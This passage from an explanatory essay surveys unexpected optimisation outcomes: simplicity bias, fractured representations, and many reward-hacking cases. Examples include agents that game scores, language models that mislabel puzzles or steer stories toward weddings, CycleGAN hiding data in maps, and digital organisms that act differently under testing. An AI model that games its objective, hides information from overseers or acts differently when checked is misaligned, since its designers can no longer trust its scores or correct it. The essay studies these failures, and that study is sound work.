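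The limit does not guarantee that a given simple output is common. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) points out that many are rare, and that researchers do not fully understand which systems show the bias. To show it, a system should have many more inputs than outputs, and the rule that maps inputs to outputs should itself be simple.

Simplicity bias is hard to reconcile with the idea that search generally prefers complicated results, but easier to reconcile with the cases above. Random sampling favours simple outputs, but selection discards those that score badly, so if only complicated outputs score well, only complicated ones remain. Simplicity bias also concerns what a network computes, whereas much of the surprise in the addition networks came from how they compute it. Many different settings of the weights give the same answers,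 and the bias towards simple functions does not determine which one training will reach.

### Complex by what measure?

Babak Hodjat had the opposite surprise, a solution that looked too short to be correct. He was testing EC-star, a system that spreads an evolutionary search over many computers, on a multiplexer problem. In this problem, a program must read some of its inputs as an address and output whichever of the other inputs that address points to. With two address bits and four others, there are 64 cases. Lehman and colleagues report that the evolved solutions seemed to have too few rules to cover every case, so the experimenters suspected a bug in the scoring. They tested all the cases and found that every answer was correct.

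The solution relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, and relying on order can make rules shorter. For example, "if it is raining, take an umbrella" can be followed by just "take sunglasses" for someone who stops at the first rule that applies, but someone who follows every rule needs the second one to say "if it is not raining". The way Hodjat's software evaluated the rules partly replaced the missing conditions, much as Thompson's chip relied on physical effects that a diagram of its 32 cells does not show.

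The usual measure of complexity in this field is description length, the length of the shortest complete description of something in a given language. When the description is a program in a general programming language that prints the thing, this length is its Kolmogorov complexity. No general method can calculate it, so researchers estimate it, for example by seeing how much a file can be compressed. Something can look complex and still have a short description. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) uses the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* with *rx*(1 − *x*), where *r* is fixed. With *r* = 4 and a start at 0.2, it gives 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and so on without settling down. The sequence looks random, but the formula and starting value describe it completely.

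Description length also depends on the language. In a language with a symbol for "equals", EQU takes one operation, but in Avida it takes five nands plus the instructions that connect them. Switching from one general programming language to another changes the description length by no more than the length of a program that translates between them. This change is tiny relative to a huge file, but it can be larger than the difference in description length between two small mechanisms.

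A fair assessment therefore compares addition by waves with other methods the network could build from its own operations, which are multiplication, addition and a few simple fixed functions. A complete table of answers for modulus 113 has 12,769 entries. The wave method needs a cosine and a sine for each of the 113 numbers at five frequencies, or 1,130 values, plus the weights that combine them and read off the answer. An exact comparison would include those weights and the precision of every value, but the wave method is clearly more compact than memorising the table.

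The number of parts a solution needs depends on the network's building blocks. A network with units that compute a sine can produce a repeating wave with a single unit, while a network without them has to assemble the wave from many pieces.

### One picture, two networks

Two networks can compute exactly the same function through mechanisms of very different complexity. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. The researchers could also display each hidden unit's activity as a picture to see what that unit contributed.

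Users of Picbreeder, a picture-breeding website, evolved one of the networks, which draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual method of small weight adjustments, to train the other to reproduce the skull's colours. The trained network had the same layout of units as a layered version of the evolved one but started from random weights. The two networks' pictures look identical.

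In the evolved network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears early and persists through the layers. Different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network has many more, most of which look nothing like a skull, and its symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make one eye wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that mean nothing to a person.

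Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be a single idea, such as the symmetry of the two sides, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too.

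Inheritance seems to have given the evolved skull a structure that later changes could build on, though it left Krcah's creature with a useless fin. Picbreeder's networks start small and gain units over the generations, and a new unit that receives a symmetrical pattern can easily pass on the symmetry.

The trained network still looked disordered when the researchers examined combinations of units instead of single ones, and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. A serious limitation of the comparison is that the two networks differ in more than the training method. People chose the evolved pictures at every step without setting out to make a skull, and the network grew as they did so. The trained network had a fixed layout and a finished picture to copy. Any of these differences could be responsible for the disorder. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the main cause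 is the pursuit of a single fixed objective, not gradient descent itself. If so, evolution towards a fixed target should often produce the same disorder.

Their evidence about language models is weaker. In all three trials, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 instead of 9 all three times. The type of object evidently affected the sum, which is a sign of entanglement but does not prove that the model had separate mechanisms for adding the two types. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors can disappear in larger models but argue that the fractures may remain underneath, so testing the hypothesis requires examining the mechanism. The results so far are mixed. The many overlapping rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models look fractured, but the small network for modular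 addition, which learned by gradient descent, replaced thousands of memorised answers with one general method.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis by distinguishing observation from intervention. Two networks can produce the same outputs and still respond differently when someone intervenes in them, as the two skull networks do. Either network is enough for someone who only wants to print the skull, but someone who wants the same skull with a wider mouth can get it from the evolved network by adjusting one weight, and would probably have to retrain the other.

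## Solutions that score well and miss the purpose

Both skull networks draw the right picture, even though one is disorderly inside. But GenProg's empty list earned full marks without sorting anything. Such a solution is an exploit: it scores well on the objective but misses its purpose. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

### When a higher score means a worse result

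To say that a solution misses its purpose, one needs a measure of the purpose as well as a score. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore compare two rewards. The true reward measures what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one that training increases. Write *T*(π) for the total true reward that a policy π collects on average, and *P*(π) for its total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has two policies available, π and π′, for which

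*P*(π′) > *P*(π) and *T*(π′) < *T*(π).

Switching from policy π to policy π′ raises the score but makes the result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a three-room house. The true reward is one point for each clean room, and the table compares it with two proxies that leave something out.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy that counts attic and bedroom | Proxy that counts attic only |
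|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks the first row above the second, although the second leaves the house cleaner. The proxy that counts two rooms is unhackable because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one, though it gives some of them the same score, as in the last two rows.

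Small changes in the true reward can determine whether a proxy is hackable. Suppose the true reward is 1 point for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. A proxy that gives one point for every room is still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together a higher score than the kitchen alone, even though their true reward is only 2.5.

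These results assume that the robot follows a fixed plan. If it can also choose at random, even the two-room proxy fails. Cleaning the attic and kitchen gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. A robot that cleans the attic and bedroom with a probability of 0.6, and otherwise does nothing, averages 1.2 on both, so its proxy reward is higher but its true reward is lower. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when every policy is available, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

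They acknowledge that the definition is strict, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which calls it canonical, repeats the point. A single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if no search would ever find that pair. A dishwashing robot could in principle do more good by solving climate change than by washing dishes, but nobody expects it to discover how. So even when two rewards are hackable, only experiments can show whether a search will find an exploit.

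The underlying idea is much older. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. In machine learning, the proxy and the true reward often rise together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The early agreement can lead researchers to trust the proxy.

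Designers often use a proxy because the real goal provides too little feedback to guide the search. In the computer game NetHack, for example, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back. Dharna and colleagues explain that agents succeed so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for success alone, so researchers commonly use the game score, which also counts gold, monsters killed and progress downwards. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters.

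### CoastRunners

A well-known exploit in reinforcement learning comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained to play it. People who play the game try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race, and used the score as the reward.

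The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each circle to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally. In the definition's terms, π is racing and π′ is circling.

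A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the course has 60 targets and takes two minutes, while the boat can circle the lagoon in five seconds and hit three targets each time. In two minutes it completes 24 circles and hits 72 targets, 20 per cent more than on the course. If the targets took ten seconds to reappear, it would hit only 36, and racing would score higher. The rule for awarding points is the same in both cases, so a designer has to examine the reward and the environment together, as Dharna and colleagues also conclude.

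OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. But human feedback is also a score. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched pairs of video clips of a robot hand and picked the one in which it came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

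### Flaws in the score

Dharna and colleagues separate exploits that depend on a flawed objective from exploits that depend on a flawed environment (the simulated or real world in which the agent acts). Experiments with small battles in the computer game StarCraft II produced both. Researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields, but some shields grow back. The agents exploited this flaw in the objective by letting these enemies recover and then damaging them again. In other runs, the agents exploited the environment by leaving the area in which the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well, so the rewards rose although the agents had learned nothing about fighting.

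The researchers fixed the second problem by changing the boundary so that the built-in player no longer stepped in. Dharna and colleagues note that if they had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. So the classification depends partly on which part someone chose to fix, but it is still useful because the two kinds of flaw need different checks.

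In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies of simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, together with the networks that controlled them. Lehman and colleagues recount that he measured a creature's fitness on land as its average speed during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements, but the early creatures became tall and rigid and scored well by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further.

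A tower that tips over without sliding moves its centre sideways by half its height. A 10-metre tower's centre moves 5 metres, an average of 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Greater height is presumably much easier to evolve than coordinated leg movement. Sims removed the advantage by letting each creature fall and settle before he started measuring.

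Peter Krcah, whose swimming creature kept a useless fin, had similar trouble when he bred creatures to jump. He first measured fitness by the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that never moved. He then measured the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower scored nothing. Some of the new creatures appeared to jump almost ten times as high. Each had a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

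The table compares Krcah's two measures with a third, the gap between the ground and the lowest part of the body at that moment. The 70-centimetre heights are invented, and all the values are approximate.

| Measure | 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm | 70 cm tower that stands still | 70 cm pole that somersaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest centre of gravity | 15 cm | 35 cm | 60 cm |
| Highest point of the block that started lowest | 7 cm | 0 cm | 70 cm |
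| Largest gap under the whole body | 7 cm | 0 cm | close to 0 cm |

The third measure ranks the real jumper first, and it looks obvious once someone has seen the other two fail.

Anyone who watches a video of these creatures can see what is wrong. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, describe an exploit that the naked eye cannot detect. CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of picture, and they trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turned photographs into maps, and another turned maps into photographs. The training objective had two parts:

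- **Realism.** The results had to look like genuine maps and photographs to two further networks that acted as judges.
- **Return to the original.** A photograph turned into a map and back again had to match the original photograph, and likewise for a map.

The second part was meant to make each map represent the contents of its photograph, so that a building in one became a building in the other. But a map leaves out most of what a photograph shows. Two houses that differ only in roof colour look the same on it, so nobody could recover both colours from an ordinary map. CycleGAN recovered such details anyway. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The map showed only plain grey there, yet the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places.

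The first network had stored the missing details in the map as a faint pattern of pixels, and the second network had learned to decode it. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, variation appeared in areas of the map that had looked uniform. Adding random noise of about three levels, on a brightness scale of 256, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG file, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the picture had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the fine pattern, not in the streets and buildings that a person would see.

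In another test, they separately edited a tree into two different places in a field and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the second network produced a photograph with both trees, so the hidden code was orderly enough for them to combine messages in it.

The networks satisfied both parts of the objective, producing maps that looked real and recovering the photographs almost intact, but they did not learn the kind of translation that the second part was supposed to encourage. The designers had in effect asked for something impossible, since an ordinary map cannot hold all the detail in a photograph. Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing information, so that training is less likely to make the networks hide it in the picture.

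### Flaws in the environment

A falling tower obeys the laws of physics, but some of Sims's other creatures did not. Lehman and colleagues report that several of his swimmers reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. His simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats speed and force as constant during each step. Errors build up when things move fast. The textbook example is a weight that oscillates on a spring. At every step, the method multiplies the weight's energy by

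1 + (ωΔ*t*)²

where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates and Δ*t* is the length of a step. If ωΔ*t* is 0.01, a hundred steps add about 1 per cent to the energy. If the weight oscillates ten times as fast, a hundred steps multiply the energy by 2.7. A real spring gains nothing, but a simulated creature can turn an error of this sort into speed.

Sims's jumping creatures benefited from a different bug. When they knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air. After Sims corrected such errors, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

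Commercial software has similar flaws. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) applied a simple evolutionary algorithm to Atari games, including Q\*bert, in which a character hops between platforms. A neural network with about 1.7 million weights chose the moves. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of the network, let each play a game, and combined the weights of the 50 highest-scoring copies.

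Lehman and colleagues describe two bugs that the search found. In one, the character lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it. The player earns points for the enemy's death but does not lose a life, so the character can repeat the trick indefinitely. The other bug was previously unknown. If the character completes the first level in a particular sequence, the game does not advance to the second. Instead, the platforms blink and the player quickly gains points while the character moves about seemingly at random. This raised the record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million, although the game's counter only goes up to 99,999 and rolled over many times. The game's original developers had not known about the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

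The exploit was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Q\*bert and tested each in 30 games. The networks' average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. The best network's scores had a standard deviation of 433,050. That average and spread would fit a network that scored nearly a million in about eight games and a few thousand or less in the other 22. Each game began with a random delay, and the winning sequence evidently worked after only some of these delays.

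Whether exploiting the bug defeats the purpose depends on why someone is training the agent. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that Atari games serve as tests of learning algorithms. In such a test, it doesn't matter if a high score comes from a loophole, and finding the loophole is even a good sign. But someone who wanted a network that could play through the levels of Q\*bert would have no use for this network.

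The flaw in Q\*bert was a programmer's mistake, but some researchers now train agents in environments that are themselves neural networks and have flaws that nobody wrote. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment published in 2018 by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained one network to compress the frames of the computer game Doom and another to predict what would happen next. Together the networks formed a world model, a learned imitation of the game. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation, where monsters shot fireballs at the player.

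In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting in some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish. Moving in these ways doesn't have those effects in the real Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a controller trained like this easily finds situations that were rare in the world model's training data, where the model's predictions are wrong. Their controller could also read the model's internal state, which a player of the real game never sees.

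*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this problem by analogy with the definition of hackable rewards. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two environments, the learned one and the real one. The pair is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the learned environment but worse in the real one. Every exploitable pair can be restated as a pair of hackable rewards, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose one reward gives an agent points for pressing a red button and another gives it points for pressing a blue one. These rewards are hackable, but a mistaken model of what happens after each press doesn't change which button is rewarded.

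The two problems also differ when an agent has only a short list of policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues showed that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, except in a special case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds as a correction. Learned environments have no such guarantee, but the paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while meeting a looser standard of safety. Short plans help because errors accumulate. If a model predicts each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it gets a 10-step plan entirely right about 90 per cent of the time and a 100-step plan about 37 per cent of the time.

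### Hide-and-seek

Dharna and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment at OpenAI in which Bowen Baker and others trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The playground had ramps, blocks and walls that the agents could move and lock in place, and the hiders got a head start. The researchers rewarded each team for hiding or seeking successfully and hoped that competition would lead the agents to invent strategies.

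In the first version of the hide-and-seek game, the playground had no edges. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away endlessly, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalised agents for leaving it. After that, the agents learned the strategies the researchers had wanted. The hiders blocked the entrances to their rooms with boxes, and the seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.

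The same hide-and-seek training later produced strategies that the researchers had not wanted. The seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent move itself even when it was off the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall and out of the playground, where the seekers could not reach it.

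The seekers' reward is the same whether they climb a ramp or surf on a box, since both help them find the hiders. The designers preferred strategies that a person might try, but they had no score for that. The definition by Skalse and colleagues requires a true reward, so it cannot be used here to decide whether box surfing is an exploit. It is an exploit for someone who plans to use the controllers in real robots, because no robot can propel a box by pushing on itself. But someone studying whether competition leads agents to use tools could arguably consider it a good example of tool use in a world with odd physics. Krakovna and colleagues place desirable and undesirable surprises on a single spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart.

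### Language models

An agent that starts from random weights has no information about its designers' intentions beyond the reward. Dharna and colleagues argue that language models have mostly moved the problem of exploits to new places, though one might expect these models to use fewer exploits because they have trained on vast amounts of human writing.

A system called ACES used one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle required, aiming to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. In one test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began to put comments at the top of simple programs that listed advanced skills as requirements. The second model copied those skills into its labels, and the archive filled up with puzzles that looked varied. The researchers solved the problem by showing the second model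 only the code. The first model need not have intended to deceive anyone, because the system filed each puzzle by its label regardless of what the code did.

A language model can also exploit a score that another model has learned from people. Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a model to write text that a second model would rate as positive. The first model began to turn every story into a wedding party. Usually the change was smooth, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano suggested that the second model measured positive feeling poorly and rated weddings as positive with more confidence than other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation of any story.

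In NetHack, knowledge taken from a language model seems to have helped an agent find an exploit that earlier agents had missed. Martin Klissarov and others trained a reward function on a language model's judgements of what counts as progress, then used it to train an agent. The agent's task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The software recorded success in 40 per cent of attempts, far more than the researchers had expected, but the agent had never left the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made the player's character hallucinate. Other monsters then kept changing appearance, and when one next to the character happened to look like the Oracle, the software counted the task as complete.

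Human examples can also steer an agent away from an exploit. OpenAI trained an agent for the game Minecraft on videos of people playing, then rewarded it for obtaining certain items. By clicking on a recipe and closing the window at the right moment, the agent could make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. It received the reward but could not use the item to make anything else. An agent whose first training had concentrated on the opening minutes of human games avoided this exploit. The researchers attributed this to its existing strong tendency to make basic tools properly.

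More capable agents may be more likely to find exploits. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested agents in four environments built with flawed rewards, varying their network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. The more capable agents often achieved a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. According to Skalse and colleagues, a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of the paper's nine settings. The experiments are several years old and their designers chose the flaws, so this figure does not show how often exploits occur in ordinary use.

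### Whose mistake is it?

One can object that these are ordinary specification errors, and that the search did exactly what its designers asked. Krakovna and colleagues agree that the cause is the task specification, not the learning algorithm. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down. A more careful designer might also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

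Care alone does not prevent these errors. Krakovna and colleagues describe the false assumptions behind them as details that never occurred to the designer, so checking a list of known risks would not catch them. Dharna and colleagues add that most experienced researchers expect a new reward function to have loopholes, and they recommend distrusting it even after extensive tests. Testing with one search algorithm is little guide to what a stronger one will find. NetHack's Oracle task, for example, had always contained a flaw that earlier algorithms had never found.

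Repairs can fail for the same reason. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to prevent a population from evolving to copy itself faster. Lehman and colleagues report that his system paused after every mutation, tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

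The mathematics also suggests that there is a limit to how much wording the objective better can help. If every policy is available, any proxy that ranks even two policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must restrict the policies an agent can use, limit how hard it optimises, or rely on something other than optimisation. They also recommend checking a trained policy before use, however good its score.

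William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and used the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had not ruled this out. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

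## Unforeseen strategies in games and robots

Punch's carbon arrangements scored well but were useless to the physicists. A valid unforeseen solution does what the designers wanted, but in a way they had not considered or had thought impossible. Many of the best-known examples come from robots and games. The rules of a game usually determine whether a strategy succeeded, but people can disagree about what a robot's task was.

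### Walking without feet

A search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates tends to lose unusual ones before they have had time to improve. Quality-diversity search instead keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used a quality-diversity algorithm called MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries, so that if it broke a leg it could choose from a large stock of ready-made gaits instead of learning to walk again from scratch.

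In their system, 36 numbers describe a gait, including how far each joint swings and when. The researchers classified gaits by the share of time each foot spends on the ground, using the values 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. Five values for each of six feet make 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait, and MAP-Elites keeps a map with one cell for each kind. It works as follows:

1. Generate some random gaits and run each one in a simulator to find its speed and its cell.
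2. Store a gait if its cell is empty or if it is faster than the gait already there.
3. Pick a stored gait at random and make a copy with random changes.
4. Test the copy, store or discard it by the rule in step 2, and return to step 3.

After 40 million rounds, which took about two weeks on one computer, the map contained about 13,000 gaits.

An ordinary search for speed would drop a gait of 0.05 metres per second once it had found others that reach 0.3. MAP-Elites keeps the slow gait if nothing faster exists in its cell. Altered copies of it can then be faster, or belong in an empty neighbouring cell. Cully and colleagues explain that searching this way is much quicker than running a separate search for each kind of solution, because good solutions of different kinds often have a lot in common.

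One cell was reserved for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground, and Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought it impossible to fill. MAP-Elites filled it with a gait in which the simulated robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulator ignored the first few tenths of a second of each test, so the flip did not count.

The elbow gait was a by-product, and the map served its main purpose well. When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures its actual speed, and corrects the predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeats this until a gait's measured speed exceeds 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. The table compares the median speeds of the gaits it found with those of a widely used hand-designed gait.

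| Condition of the robot | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait found from the map (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four cases with an unrepaired injury, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight trials.

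### Invention or loose wording

The elbow gait met the researchers' request, since they wanted the fastest gait of each kind and had not required the robot to stay upright. A robot that had lost the use of all its feet might even need it. But someone who wanted the robot to carry a load on its back could not use this gait, and would conclude that the task was missing a requirement.

A simulated humanoid did something very similar years later. In a standard test, a two-legged figure must move forward as fast as possible, and the simulator normally ends a trial when the torso drops below a set height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this cutoff saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot that walks well for ten seconds and then thrashes on the floor gets a low total score, which hides the value of its early steps.

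In 2024 Sumeet Batra and others removed the cutoff to see what an algorithm combining quality-diversity search with reinforcement learning would find. They too classified gaits by how long each foot touched the ground and assumed that no gait could reduce that time to zero. The humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, as if gliding, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

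Lehman and colleagues list elbow walking among unexpected but valid solutions. Dharna and colleagues list hip gliding among exploits of a badly constrained environment and call the elbow gait a similar exploit. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both collections and the behaviours hardly differ, so the disagreement must be about the task. Hip gliding succeeds as a way of moving without feet but fails as a way of walking, and the cutoff had been the only part of the test that required staying upright. Batra's team removed it on purpose while looking for variety, which is a good reason to count their result as valid.

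MAP-Elites also found an unexpected way for a robot arm to grip a small box. The researchers wanted a collection of movements that would put the box in as many different places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm only to push the box around clumsily. Lehman and colleagues report that the arm instead pushed the box towards its own base, then swept across the table so fast that the box forced the fingers open and stuck between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

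This undermined the experiment, because the researchers had wanted to see what the arm could do without grasping. The same solution would be a real invention for someone who had to move a box with a broken gripper, provided that it also worked outside the simulator. It might not, because a force that makes a simulated finger give way could jam or snap a real one.

In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen got a similar result without deliberately disabling anything. They were evolving neural networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target in the air. After they changed the simulator, the search took five times as long. The change had accidentally switched off the arm's main motor, so the arm could not turn towards distant targets. It still reached them by slowly moving its elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, so that its momentum turned the whole robot. The solution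 met every standard the researchers had set, and it exposed the bug.

A solution can also meet the goal perfectly while depending on a detail of the test. Laura Grabowski and others evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it. The organisms could not sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step past it. But one organism evolved a step counter, stopped exactly at the end, and got a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues rightly call this unexpectedly elegant, but an organism that stops after a fixed number of steps would presumably stop in the wrong place on a longer trail.

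### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to enclose more of the board than their opponent. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to stop the opponent from expanding towards the centre.

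In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, says that Go players learn from an early age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth, above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players usually object to such a move because it invites the opponent to extend along the fourth line and take a broad strip of territory at the edge. In return, the player gets influence over the centre, which is harder to turn into points.

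AlphaGo chose its moves with two neural networks and a search. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the policy network proposes moves and the value network predicts the winner. The system first learned from thousands of games between human experts, then improved by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo put the probability of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, a figure that did not measure how good the move was, according to Brinkmann and colleagues in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022).

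The search combined the two kinds of information. It ran many simulations, each of which followed a line of play to a new position and estimated who was winning there. Slightly simplified, each simulation began with the move that had the highest value of

average result + *c* × *P* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*)

where *P* is the probability from the policy network, *N* is the number of simulations so far, *n* is the number that began with this move, and *c* is a constant. The average result runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and an untried move starts at 0. The second term gives likely moves an early advantage, which shrinks as the search tries them more often.

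Suppose there are only two moves, a conventional one with a probability of nearly 1 and a strange one with a probability of 0.0001. Let *c* be 5, and suppose the conventional move leads to an even game. The search keeps trying the conventional move until its bonus has fallen to the level of the strange one's, which takes about 10,000 simulations:

- Conventional move: 5 × 1 × 100 ÷ 10,001 ≈ 0.05
- Strange move: 5 × 0.0001 × 100 ÷ 1 = 0.05

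The search then tries the strange move, which a shorter search would never have reached. If the result is +0.1, a winning chance of 55 per cent, and later simulations give similar results, the strange move stays ahead until about 40,000 simulations have been run. By then, 30,000 have gone to the strange move and 10,000 to the conventional one. AlphaGo played the move with the most simulations, so it would choose the strange one.

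The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* likewise argues that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability. It adds that the search involved chance, so the same trained program might not have played the move every time.

The move confused many of the experts watching. Silver recalls that some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who was watching with colleagues at DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the commentator there stopped in surprise, and that the group spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go. Lee took 12 minutes to reply. He later said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind.

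AlphaGo won the game, and Silver credits Move 37 with forming a pattern in the centre that decided it, but we can't tell from one win how much a single move contributed. Lee won the fourth game after playing Move 78, which had an equally low estimated probability of being played. This kind of search gives an unlikely move few simulations unless the early ones look good, which made Move 37 hard to find and also makes an opponent's unlikely replies hard to deal with.

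### Strategies that experts had rejected

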